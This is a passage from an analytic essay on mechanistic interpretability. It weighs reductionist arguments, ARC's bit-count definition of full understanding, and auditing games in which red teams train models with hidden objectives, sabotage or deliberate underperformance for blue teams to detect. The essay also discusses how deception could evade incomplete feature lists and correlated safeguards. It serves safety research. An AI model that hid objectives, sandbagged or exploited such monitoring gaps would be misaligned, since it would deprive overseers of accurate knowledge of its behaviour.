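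The standard of finding a role for every component is closest to what Sharkey and colleagues mean by reverse engineering. Even OpenAI's sparse networks don't meet it. Leo Gao says that randomly chosen neurons in these networks are generally much less interpretable than those in the circuits his team isolated. He hopes better methods will lead to an interpretable version of GPT-1, an early language model, and that studying it would help researchers build an interpretable GPT-2.

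A commenter under his post considered several of the readings. In one, full understanding means that a particular person can answer arbitrary questions about a network without handing them to another system. The commenter thought this unattainable, because AI models absorb much of the detail of the world and no human can hold it all. In another, the person can take as long as she likes over each question and look up only the relevant details. The commenter argued that a perfect answer would still require all the detail, because she would have to show that no structure elsewhere in the network invalidates it.

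An even weaker claim is that her answers would be much more reliable than those of pragmatic methods, though short of proof. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this, but now thinks self-repair and negative heads make it hard in practice. In any case, the commenter sees little reason to call such a modest aim "ambitious" rather than "pragmatic".

To be sure of an answer, one has to establish limits on how the rest of the network could affect it, which can take much less than a full description of the rest. Gross and colleagues' shorter proofs about small networks are an example. The commenter therefore moves too quickly from answers to assurance, but is probably right in practice about large networks, because the errors in such proofs add up.

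How complete an understanding must be also depends on the question. To find out why a model answered "Austin" to one prompt, researchers can intervene on that prompt and see what changes. Whether a model will ever deceive its developers depends on how it responds to every possible prompt, so overlooking a single mechanism could make the answer wrong.

Some researchers have given up on assurance as a goal. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says that interpretability researchers became too attached to a few narrow hopes, such as completely reverse engineering a model to be certain that it contains no deception. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* tentatively argues that human researchers will never make interpretability truly reliable. But it leaves room for less reliable methods, since they could still make early powerful systems safer.

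Another commenter under Leo Gao's post, a mathematician, asked whether there might be a good explanation for each small region of a network's possible inputs but none for the whole. A patient researcher could then explain the network's answer to any particular prompt, but there would be no general principles to find, even about that one network. Existing circuits don't rule this out, because each covers a narrow task.

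Researchers could know general principles without knowing what most of a network's components do, just as geneticists understood segregation long before anyone sequenced a genome. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* proposes a "learning mechanics" that would explain how and why mechanisms form during training, whereas mechanistic interpretability has mostly described the mechanisms in trained networks.

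Any of these readings can allow for understanding that no human has. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both December posts, proposes training an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. One part of the assistant compresses the activations into a small set of concepts, and another part answers people's questions using only those concepts. People would then rely on the answers of an assistant that has the complete understanding. Rosenberg argued similarly that a list too long for human memory could still explain segregation. But people would have to trust a second network that they may understand no better than the first, although they could check many of its answers by experiment.

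### A definition in bits

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, has proposed an exact definition. In ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, its researchers suggest that confusion over what "full understanding" means is one reason the field has neglected very small networks. For them, an explanation of a model is an estimate of how well it performs, deduced from its structure without running it on examples. They judge whether the explanation is complete by adding up *surprise*:

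$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise in the explanation} + \text{surprise left over}$$

An outcome with probability $p$ has a surprise of $-\log_2 p$ bits. Finding that a weight is positive, when it could as easily have been negative, therefore adds 1 bit of surprise. Researchers fully understand a model if the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimization used to select the model. Roughly, this means that the explanation contains no more coincidences than training had to produce.

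ARC's smallest worked example is a network with 10 parameters that identifies the smaller of two numbers and gets about 1 input in 13,000 wrong. The explanation depends on the signs and sizes of the weights (14 bits), on which of two coefficients is larger in each of four regions of the input (4 bits), and on two pairs of coefficients that are equal to within about one part in $2^{11}$ (2 × 11 = 22 bits). These total 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains. Training probably had to make those pairs nearly equal, so ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

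The largest network they think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They found approximate roles for 5 of the 16 neurons in a 432-parameter network, but most of the others are too densely connected for the same approach. They could not use what they knew to produce a good estimate of that network's accuracy.

Under this definition, an exhaustive list does not count as understanding. In the 10-parameter network, the researchers essentially checked every region one by one. In a deep network, the number of regions grows exponentially, and so does the surprise in the explanation. Kitcher made a similar complaint about explaining segregation with a list of molecular details.

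ARC's standard is far stricter than the tests that circuits have to pass, so the gap between 32 parameters and billions doesn't mean that existing circuits explain nothing. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) proposes an easier target, deducing a model's performance at least as accurately as running the model on random examples would estimate it, with the same amount of computation. ARC would consider even this a major breakthrough for the 432-parameter network.

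The definition is also narrower than the phrase "full understanding" suggests, because it concerns only how well a model does on a given range of inputs. Researchers could meet it without knowing what the model does on unfamiliar inputs, although ARC ultimately wants to estimate any quantity of interest.

### Sorting the arguments

The table shows which reductionist claim each of the main arguments concerns, and what its proponents conclude from it.

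| Argument | Claim it concerns | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A network is more than the sum of its parts (Hendrycks and Hiscott) | Ontological, from the wording | Work top-down |
| Meteorologists don't trace molecules (Hendrycks and Hiscott) | Methodological | Work top-down |
| Terabytes of weights won't fit in a paragraph (Hendrycks and Hiscott) | Epistemic | Put less into bottom-up work |
| A debugger beats printing values (Leo Gao) | Methodological | Aim for full understanding |
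| Future systems will be different (Leo Gao) | Epistemic | Aim for full understanding |
| Partial understanding was enough to steer a model (Nanda's team) | Methodological | Complete reverse engineering is unnecessary |
| People designed and built neural networks (Potts) | Ontological | Networks should be easier to explain than organisms |

Hendrycks and Hiscott use "more than the sum of its parts" to describe only weak emergence, in which a large system has properties that a few of the same components lack. This is compatible with ontological reductionism, even though the phrase sounds like a denial of it. Bottom-up researchers can agree with the premise, since they study how components interact as well as what each one does. It therefore gives no reason to prefer one method over the other.

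The weather comparison is better, because both its premise and its conclusion are about method. Forecasters should not start from molecules, but they do divide the atmosphere into parts. Their computer models split it into boxes and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. So the comparison supports using parts larger than neurons, which many bottom-up researchers already do. It is imperfect, though, because a network's weights are not interchangeable the way air molecules are.

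Researchers can also combine directions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends an older idea from the philosophy of science, that people looking for a mechanism should look "down, around and up". It argues that interpretability researchers have overlooked many of the ways behaviour can guide this search. This advice is close to Ayala's moderate version of methodological reductionism.

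The terabyte argument is strong against a complete specification that a person can keep in mind, but weak against answering one question at a time. A kilobyte is a billionth of a terabyte, and nobody could predict everything a large model does from a paragraph. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that if a paragraph were enough, one could probably make the model itself far smaller. That is plausible if the explanation is complete enough to replace the model. ARC's analysis of the 10-parameter network, for example, let its researchers write a simpler version by hand that had perfect accuracy. But an explanation of one behaviour doesn't need to replace the model. A paragraph can describe the circuit that closes quotation marks, although the network around it does much else.

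They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago. His argument assumes that people would have found the rules by themselves. The network that learned modular addition is a small counterexample, since people could understand its method but probably wouldn't have guessed it.

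Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about edge cases holds up best. A short explanation leaves out unusual cases, and those are often the dangerous ones. Nanda's team similarly describe networks as having some legible structure behind the main behaviour and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affects performance. They think interpretability has made little progress on the tail. But the omission of edge cases counts against top-down explanations too. A single direction for honesty or for awareness of being in a test leaves out a great deal, and Hendrycks and Hiscott don't explain why it would cover edge cases any better than a circuit. Their argument is a reason not to rely on either method for assurance.

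The cited track record is mixed evidence. One of the five examples is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter to a model. Saliency maps don't break the network into components, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* covers them separately from mechanistic methods. A more relevant example is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, researchers found a group of components involved in one task, but the components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

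Leo Gao's debugger comparison is a good argument for looking inside a model, which Nanda's team also does, but not for understanding everything there, since programmers regularly fix bugs in programs they only partly understand. The commenter quoted earlier similarly objected that a vision for debugging would look quite different from Gao's. The comparison also assumes that the components have meanings people can read. A debugger is useful because a programmer wrote the program and named its variables. Researchers can already display every activation in a network, but without such names they mostly see numbers. Gao's conclusion about method therefore depends on the epistemic premise that people can describe what the components do.

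Still, a scheming model and an honest one might give the same answers in every test, and then developers would have to look inside to tell them apart. Another commenter added that optimizing against a warning signal encourages the model to hide the problem. A deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause instead.

His argument about future systems also has a gap. Only general principles carry over to new systems, and a full account of one network might not apply to any other. Even networks with the same architecture use different heads for the indirect-object task. Leo Gao hopes that small models will reveal recurring patterns that help researchers understand larger ones. That hope is reasonable, but it adds a premise to the argument. Nanda's team reply that it is hard to tell what will transfer, and that much current interpretability work doesn't transfer well.

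Nanda's team also move in places from claims about method to claims about explanation. Their main example is Anthropic's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which steering made the model less aware that it was being tested and revealed some misaligned behaviour. This one case is enough to show, as the team claim, that people can do useful work without complete reverse engineering, but it doesn't show that a deeper explanation is never needed. The team doubt that the steering itself caused the misaligned behaviour, but ruling that out would take a better understanding of what the steering direction does inside the model.

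They also want to judge reverse engineering by its results on tasks rather than by how closely it approximates a network. Whether this is fair depends on the task. Some of their proxy tasks test understanding, such as predicting the effect of an intervention or finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. An explanation that keeps failing such tests is probably wrong or incomplete. Detecting harmful prompts, however, tests only how useful an explanation is.

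Their argument that near-complete reverse engineering is far out of reach avoids this problem because both its evidence and its conclusion are about explaining networks in practice. They cite superposition across layers, self-repair, the errors that sparse autoencoders leave, and the high cost of inherently interpretable networks.

Potts argues from what networks are to what people can know about them. He says they should be much easier to understand than organisms because they are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves". But developers don't design the mechanisms that training produces, and Jonas and Kording's methods failed to explain a deterministic chip even with full access to it. Full access does remove a major obstacle that biologists face, which is a good answer to anyone who considers interpretability impossible, but Potts hasn't shown that the remaining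 obstacles are small.

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes its research programme as two bets. The first, which he considers very likely to succeed, is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. Mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising pattern of this kind, and he thinks neural networks are more complex than other computations but not fundamentally different.

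The second bet is that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training the network to do it. People can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves random maths problems by testing it, but they cannot yet work out that rate from the model's internal workings. Christiano thinks the chance of winning this bet is less than 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, but thinks the attempt is worthwhile because success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

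## Which claims a bottom-up research programme needs

Bottom-up interpretability could achieve some of its aims even if nobody ever fully understands a large network. Sharkey and colleagues therefore define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach some other practical goal. These goals include monitoring a network for signs of danger, editing it, predicting what it will do in new situations, and extracting knowledge that people don't yet have.

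How much reductionism a researcher must accept therefore depends on the aim. The table gives the weakest version of each claim that would be enough for each of four aims.

| Aim | Ontological claim | Methodological claim | Epistemic claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain one behaviour | The network has the parts that the explanation mentions | None | Some parts explain this behaviour |
| Find a hidden objective in an audit | The objective makes some difference to the parts (supervenience) | Examining the parts sometimes gives useful leads | None, since clues are enough |
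| Show that a model contains no dangerous mechanism | The system is nothing but its parts and their interactions | Researchers can divide the whole network into parts they can check | The parts explain every way that danger could arise, and nothing left over could cause it |
| Build a general theory of trained networks | A training run is nothing but its ingredients and their interactions | None | Theory reduction, for a limited set of laws |

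### Explaining one behaviour

The parts that an explanation mentions must exist and interact as described, as with the explanation of ATP synthase, but it doesn't matter what else the network contains. An explanation can fail to meet even this requirement, because a sparse autoencoder can produce features that the network doesn't use.

A bottom-up research programme does not need a methodological claim, because researchers can find the parts by working from the bottom up or from the top down. For example, they found the indirect-object circuit by working backwards from the model's output.

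The epistemic claim is a partial explanatory reduction, in which the parts cause the behaviour and don't merely accompany it. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search ordinary transcripts for unexpected behaviour and investigate its causes by editing the prompts and sampling new responses. For example, Google's Gemma model made a coding error, apparently because some parameter names were misleading. If the names did cause the error, renaming the parameters should prevent it.

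Another AI model then had to predict whether particular edits would change the behaviour. It did no better with a tool for reading the target model's activations than with the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues tried three such tools, including a sparse autoencoder. The tools usually described the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never how one led to the other. In the Gemma case, one tool helped by indicating that the model was probably generating a random integer between a minimum and a maximum. In other cases, the tools missed the relevant information or misled the predictor, which cancelled out the gains.

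The tools could only read activations, so this result doesn't count against circuits that researchers test by intervention, such as the Dallas-to-Austin circuit. The behaviours were also fairly simple, and anyone who could run the model could have tested the edits directly. But the result is good evidence that a list of active features is not yet an explanation. It also shows that people can sometimes explain a behaviour without reduction, since the prompt edits revealed causes without identifying any component.

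### Finding a hidden objective

An auditor needs to assume even less. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested auditing with a blind game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. A red team trained a model to have a hidden objective, and blue teams tried to discover it.

The objective concerned reward models, which score a model's outputs during training. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the red team gave the model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that they favour recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to hide these beliefs. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei reports that multiple blue teams succeeded and that some used interpretability tools productively.

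Human auditors can't replay a game once they know the answer, but AI agents can. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden objective in only 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. To counter this, Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and the search of training data were key to success. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so it may succeed less often in other cases.

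Another of Anthropic's examples shows why an audit needs to assume so little about how a model works. Its agent used interpretability tools to form the hypothesis that a model recommended bottled water too often. It then asked the model for advice about a trip to Switzerland, and the model suggested packing bottled water. The agent could confirm its hypothesis from this behaviour without knowing how the model produced the advice, and a wrong hypothesis would only have wasted a question.

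This is why supervenience is enough. If a model with the objective had exactly the same parts as a model without it, nobody could find the objective by examining the parts. But the feature that gave the auditor the lead doesn't have to be one of the network's real parts.

The methodological claim is also weak, and later audits suggest it should stay weak. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and let an AI agent investigate them with different tools. The agent identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58% of the time with the best tool. That tool used another AI model to write many openings for the target model to continue as plain text, outside the chat format, where the target might reveal what it hides as an assistant. Marks and colleagues had used a simpler version of this technique.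 The technique requires no access to the model's components.

Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. For those models, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit with any type of model.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a researcher had two hours to distinguish three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work from two benign ones. The researcher identified all five correctly from behaviour alone, by reading the most suspicious of about 2,100 automated test transcripts. However, the models had not been trained to conceal the sabotage. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a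 harder task. A red team trained some models to underperform on tests of ability, and gave harmless ones odd habits to cause false alarms. The blue team could not reliably tell the two groups apart, even with access to tools that look inside a model.

These games may also give misleading results about the tools, because planting a behaviour can damage a model in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 19 models with harmless planted quirks. The logit lens, a tool that translates activations from the middle of a network into likely next words, tended to reveal the quirk better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A tool might therefore fail in a game because the training damaged the model, but still work on an ordinary model.

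### Checking every feature

Finding a hidden objective is enough to show that a model has one. An audit that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because the auditors may have missed something.

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Chris Olah (2023) suggests how bottom-up work might help safety researchers establish that a model will never lie or manipulate people. Ordinary tests can't establish this because they measure average performance on a particular range of inputs. Olah thinks that if researchers had a complete set of a network's features, they could go through all of them and so, in some sense, cover all of the network's behaviour. He describes the idea as vague and highly speculative.

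Researchers who check every feature on a list and find none that is dangerous can conclude that the network contains no dangerous mechanism only if nothing outside the list could produce the danger. This is a *completeness condition*. The other aims don't require it. An explanation of why a model answered "Austin" can be correct even if the model also contains a circuit that nobody has found, and an auditor can find a hidden objective without examining every feature.

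Current lists of features are far from complete. Amodei says that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may have a billion or more concepts. If the true number is a billion, 30 million is 3% of the total, and even a list with 99% of them would omit 10 million.

A longer list of features isn't always more complete, however. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind gives the example of a network that represents nine coloured shapes using three features for colour and three for shape. A sparse autoencoder with too many features might list the nine combinations separately and miss the six features that the network uses.

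His more serious objection is that some of what a network represents may not correspond to any feature. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can represent a rule *tacitly*, in how it is disposed to behave, without storing the rule anywhere. Many small heuristics might make a chess program move its knights correctly, even if no feature represents how knights move. If a network's tendency to deceive were tacit in this sense, researchers could check every feature and still miss it.

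Even a complete list of features would not be enough to show that a model is safe, because harmless features might combine to do something harmful. Features that look alarming can also be harmless. "Scaling Monosemanticity" (2024) reported features for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned that knowing about lies is different from lying. For example, a model needs some representation of lying to recognise a lie in a novel.

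But the completeness condition doesn't require anyone to describe everything in the network. Imagine that researchers could score how harmful a model's response to an input $x$ is, and split the score into an explained part and a remainder:

$$h(x) = e(x) + r(x)$$

Suppose a response is dangerous if $h$ is above 10, and $e$ never exceeds 6. If researchers can prove that the remainder $r$ never exceeds 3, no response is dangerous, and they don't have to know what the remainder does. If they can prove only that it never exceeds 5, they can't rule out a dangerous response, even if $r$ averages 0.1 on every test they run, because the limit has to hold for every input. Gross and colleagues' proofs establish limits of this kind for tiny networks, but the errors add up too quickly for the approach to work on large ones yet.

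This aim also needs the full ontological claim, because any additional ingredient could be the dangerous one. The claim is easy to accept for the network itself, but the system has to include any tools and other programs the network can use. The methodological claim also has to be stronger, because a method for finding parts must cover the whole network, whereas for most purposes it is useful if it often works.

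Amodei has a more modest aim. He hopes for a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems. Researchers could estimate that probability from auditing games, without proving anything about the remainder. The estimate would be reliable only if planted problems are about as hard to find as accidental ones, and Wang, Bau and Wallace's results give some reason to doubt that they are.

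### A theory of training

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* makes the most explicit case for a general theory. Its proposed "learning mechanics" would start from the architecture, the data, the task and the rule that updates the weights, and derive laws about training and the networks it produces. Researchers could use other assumptions in the meantime, but would eventually have to explain those assumptions from the same starting point. In that respect, the goal of learning mechanics is theory reduction.

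One law that researchers have partly derived concerns *sharpness*, the greatest curvature of the loss (the error that training reduces) as the weights change. Suppose that training adjusts a single weight, that $x$ is the weight's distance from its best value, and that the loss is $\frac{1}{2}sx^2$, where $s$ is the sharpness. Each step moves the weight downhill by the slope, $sx$, times a step size $\eta$:

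$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \eta s x = (1 - \eta s)x$$

If $\eta$ is 0.01 and $s$ is 150, the multiplier is −0.5, so the weight overshoots the minimum but ends up half as far from it. If $s$ is 210, the multiplier is −1.1, and the weight ends up 10% further away at every step. The boundary is $s = 2/\eta$, which is 200 here.

In experiments on real networks, sharpness often rises to about $2/\eta$ during training and then stays near that level. The simple calculation explains why $2/\eta$ is special, but it predicts that training should break down above it. Damian and colleagues explained why training needn't break down. A network's loss has a more complicated shape than the calculation assumes, and the growing swings push the weights towards regions with lower sharpness. Nobody has yet explained quantitatively why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

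This is a promising but unfinished example of theory reduction. Nagel's requirement to connect the terms of the two theories is easy to meet, because sharpness is defined by the weights and the loss. Multiple realization is no obstacle either, since very different networks can have the same sharpness. The derivation is harder because it depends on approximations, so the reduction is closer to Schaffner's version, in which researchers deduce a corrected law, than to Nagel's stricter one.

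The theory would cover only part of what people want to know about networks. Its proponents don't want it to describe everything, and they compare a fully detailed theory to a map as large as the world. They prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to guarantees about the worst case, so the theory would not by itself show that a model contains no dangerous mechanism. They also expect it to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning without help from interpretability, and they don't propose to deduce that a model is deceptive from the rule that trained it. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology.

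Learning mechanics could still support bottom-up work by showing when the assumptions behind that work hold. For example, interpretability researchers often assume that features correspond to directions and that each feature matters for only a few inputs. If the theory could show when training produces such features, researchers would have better reason to trust their methods for finding parts.

The proposal does not need the methodological claim that research should start from the parts. It recommends deriving laws from the mathematics of training, but also finding regularities by experiment and explaining them afterwards.

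### Partial explanations and rare inputs

Most bottom-up work arguably needs only three modest assumptions: each network consists of its parts and their interactions, taking it apart is a useful but fallible way to study it, and the parts explain some of what it does. These are enough for explaining one behaviour and for finding a hidden objective, though both could succeed with slightly less. They are also enough for much of the monitoring and editing on Sharkey and colleagues' list. They are not enough for a general theory or for showing that a model contains no dangerous mechanism.

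The best objection, which extends Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about edge cases, is that partial explanations may fail on the rare inputs that matter most. Suppose a model does something dangerous on one prompt in a million, and an explanation correctly predicts its behaviour on 99.9% of prompts. The explanation is wrong on 1,000 prompts in every million, and the dangerous prompt could easily be one of them. Getting that prompt right too would raise the explanation's accuracy by only 0.0001 percentage points, so researchers who rely on accuracy would hardly notice.

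One participant in the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* makes a similar point about ability. Much of a language model's performance on ordinary text comes from simple patterns that far weaker models also learn. The participant roughly estimates that an explanation capturing less than 98% of GPT-4's performance might perform only as well as GPT-3.5. It could then leave out everything that made GPT-4 more capable than GPT-3.5, including whatever made it more dangerous.

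The other participant replied that the safety-relevant differences between the two models probably come from a few crucial places rather than from small improvements everywhere. If so, researchers could concentrate on those places, but they would still have to find them, and an overall score doesn't show where they are. The participant was also pessimistic about checking every feature, which might require explaining something like 99.9% of a model.

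In a 2025 interview, Robert Wiblin raised the objection with Nanda that even if researchers understood 90% of a model, deception could be in the other 10%, or in the last 1%. Nanda replied that a moderately reliable way to find deception would still be very useful alongside other safeguards.

That is a good answer if the safeguards fail in different cases. Suppose that an interpretability tool and a behavioural test each miss 10% of deceptive models. If their failures are independent, only 1% of deceptive models get past both. If they miss the same models, 10% still get through. Olah has a related worry that using AI to automate interpretability might make it fail in the same cases as other safety methods.

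The objection therefore defeats the modest assumptions only when someone uses a partial explanation to support a claim about all inputs. It doesn't apply when someone explains what a model has already done, or when an auditor discovers an objective and then confirms it.

### What top-down programmes need

Top-down researchers need much the same claims. They can explain a behaviour only if the model uses the pattern they have found, and a pattern can easily contain the right information without being used. Olah gives the example of an image model with a detector for dogs' heads. Earlier layers detect snouts, fur and eyes, and a linear probe can combine these into an accurate "dog head" signal at a layer before the model has a feature for dog heads. Top-down researchers can test causes by steering the model, although *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) contrasts concept-based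 methods with bottom-up ones on the grounds that the latter aim to uncover causes and exact computations.

In an audit, top-down methods work best when the auditor already suspects something. Few auditors would think to check whether a model believes that reward models favour chocolate in recipes. The probes in Taylor and colleagues' game tested for deception in general and correctly flagged one underperforming model, but they also falsely flagged harmless models because of habits such as overusing double negatives.

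To show that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, researchers who start from human concepts would need a list of concepts that covers every kind of danger, and the pattern for each concept would have to detect it on every input. Bottom-up researchers at least have a fixed inventory, the network's weights, although they don't yet know how to divide it completely. Researchers who start from human concepts have no such inventory, and they could not tell from the network that a concept was missing from their list.
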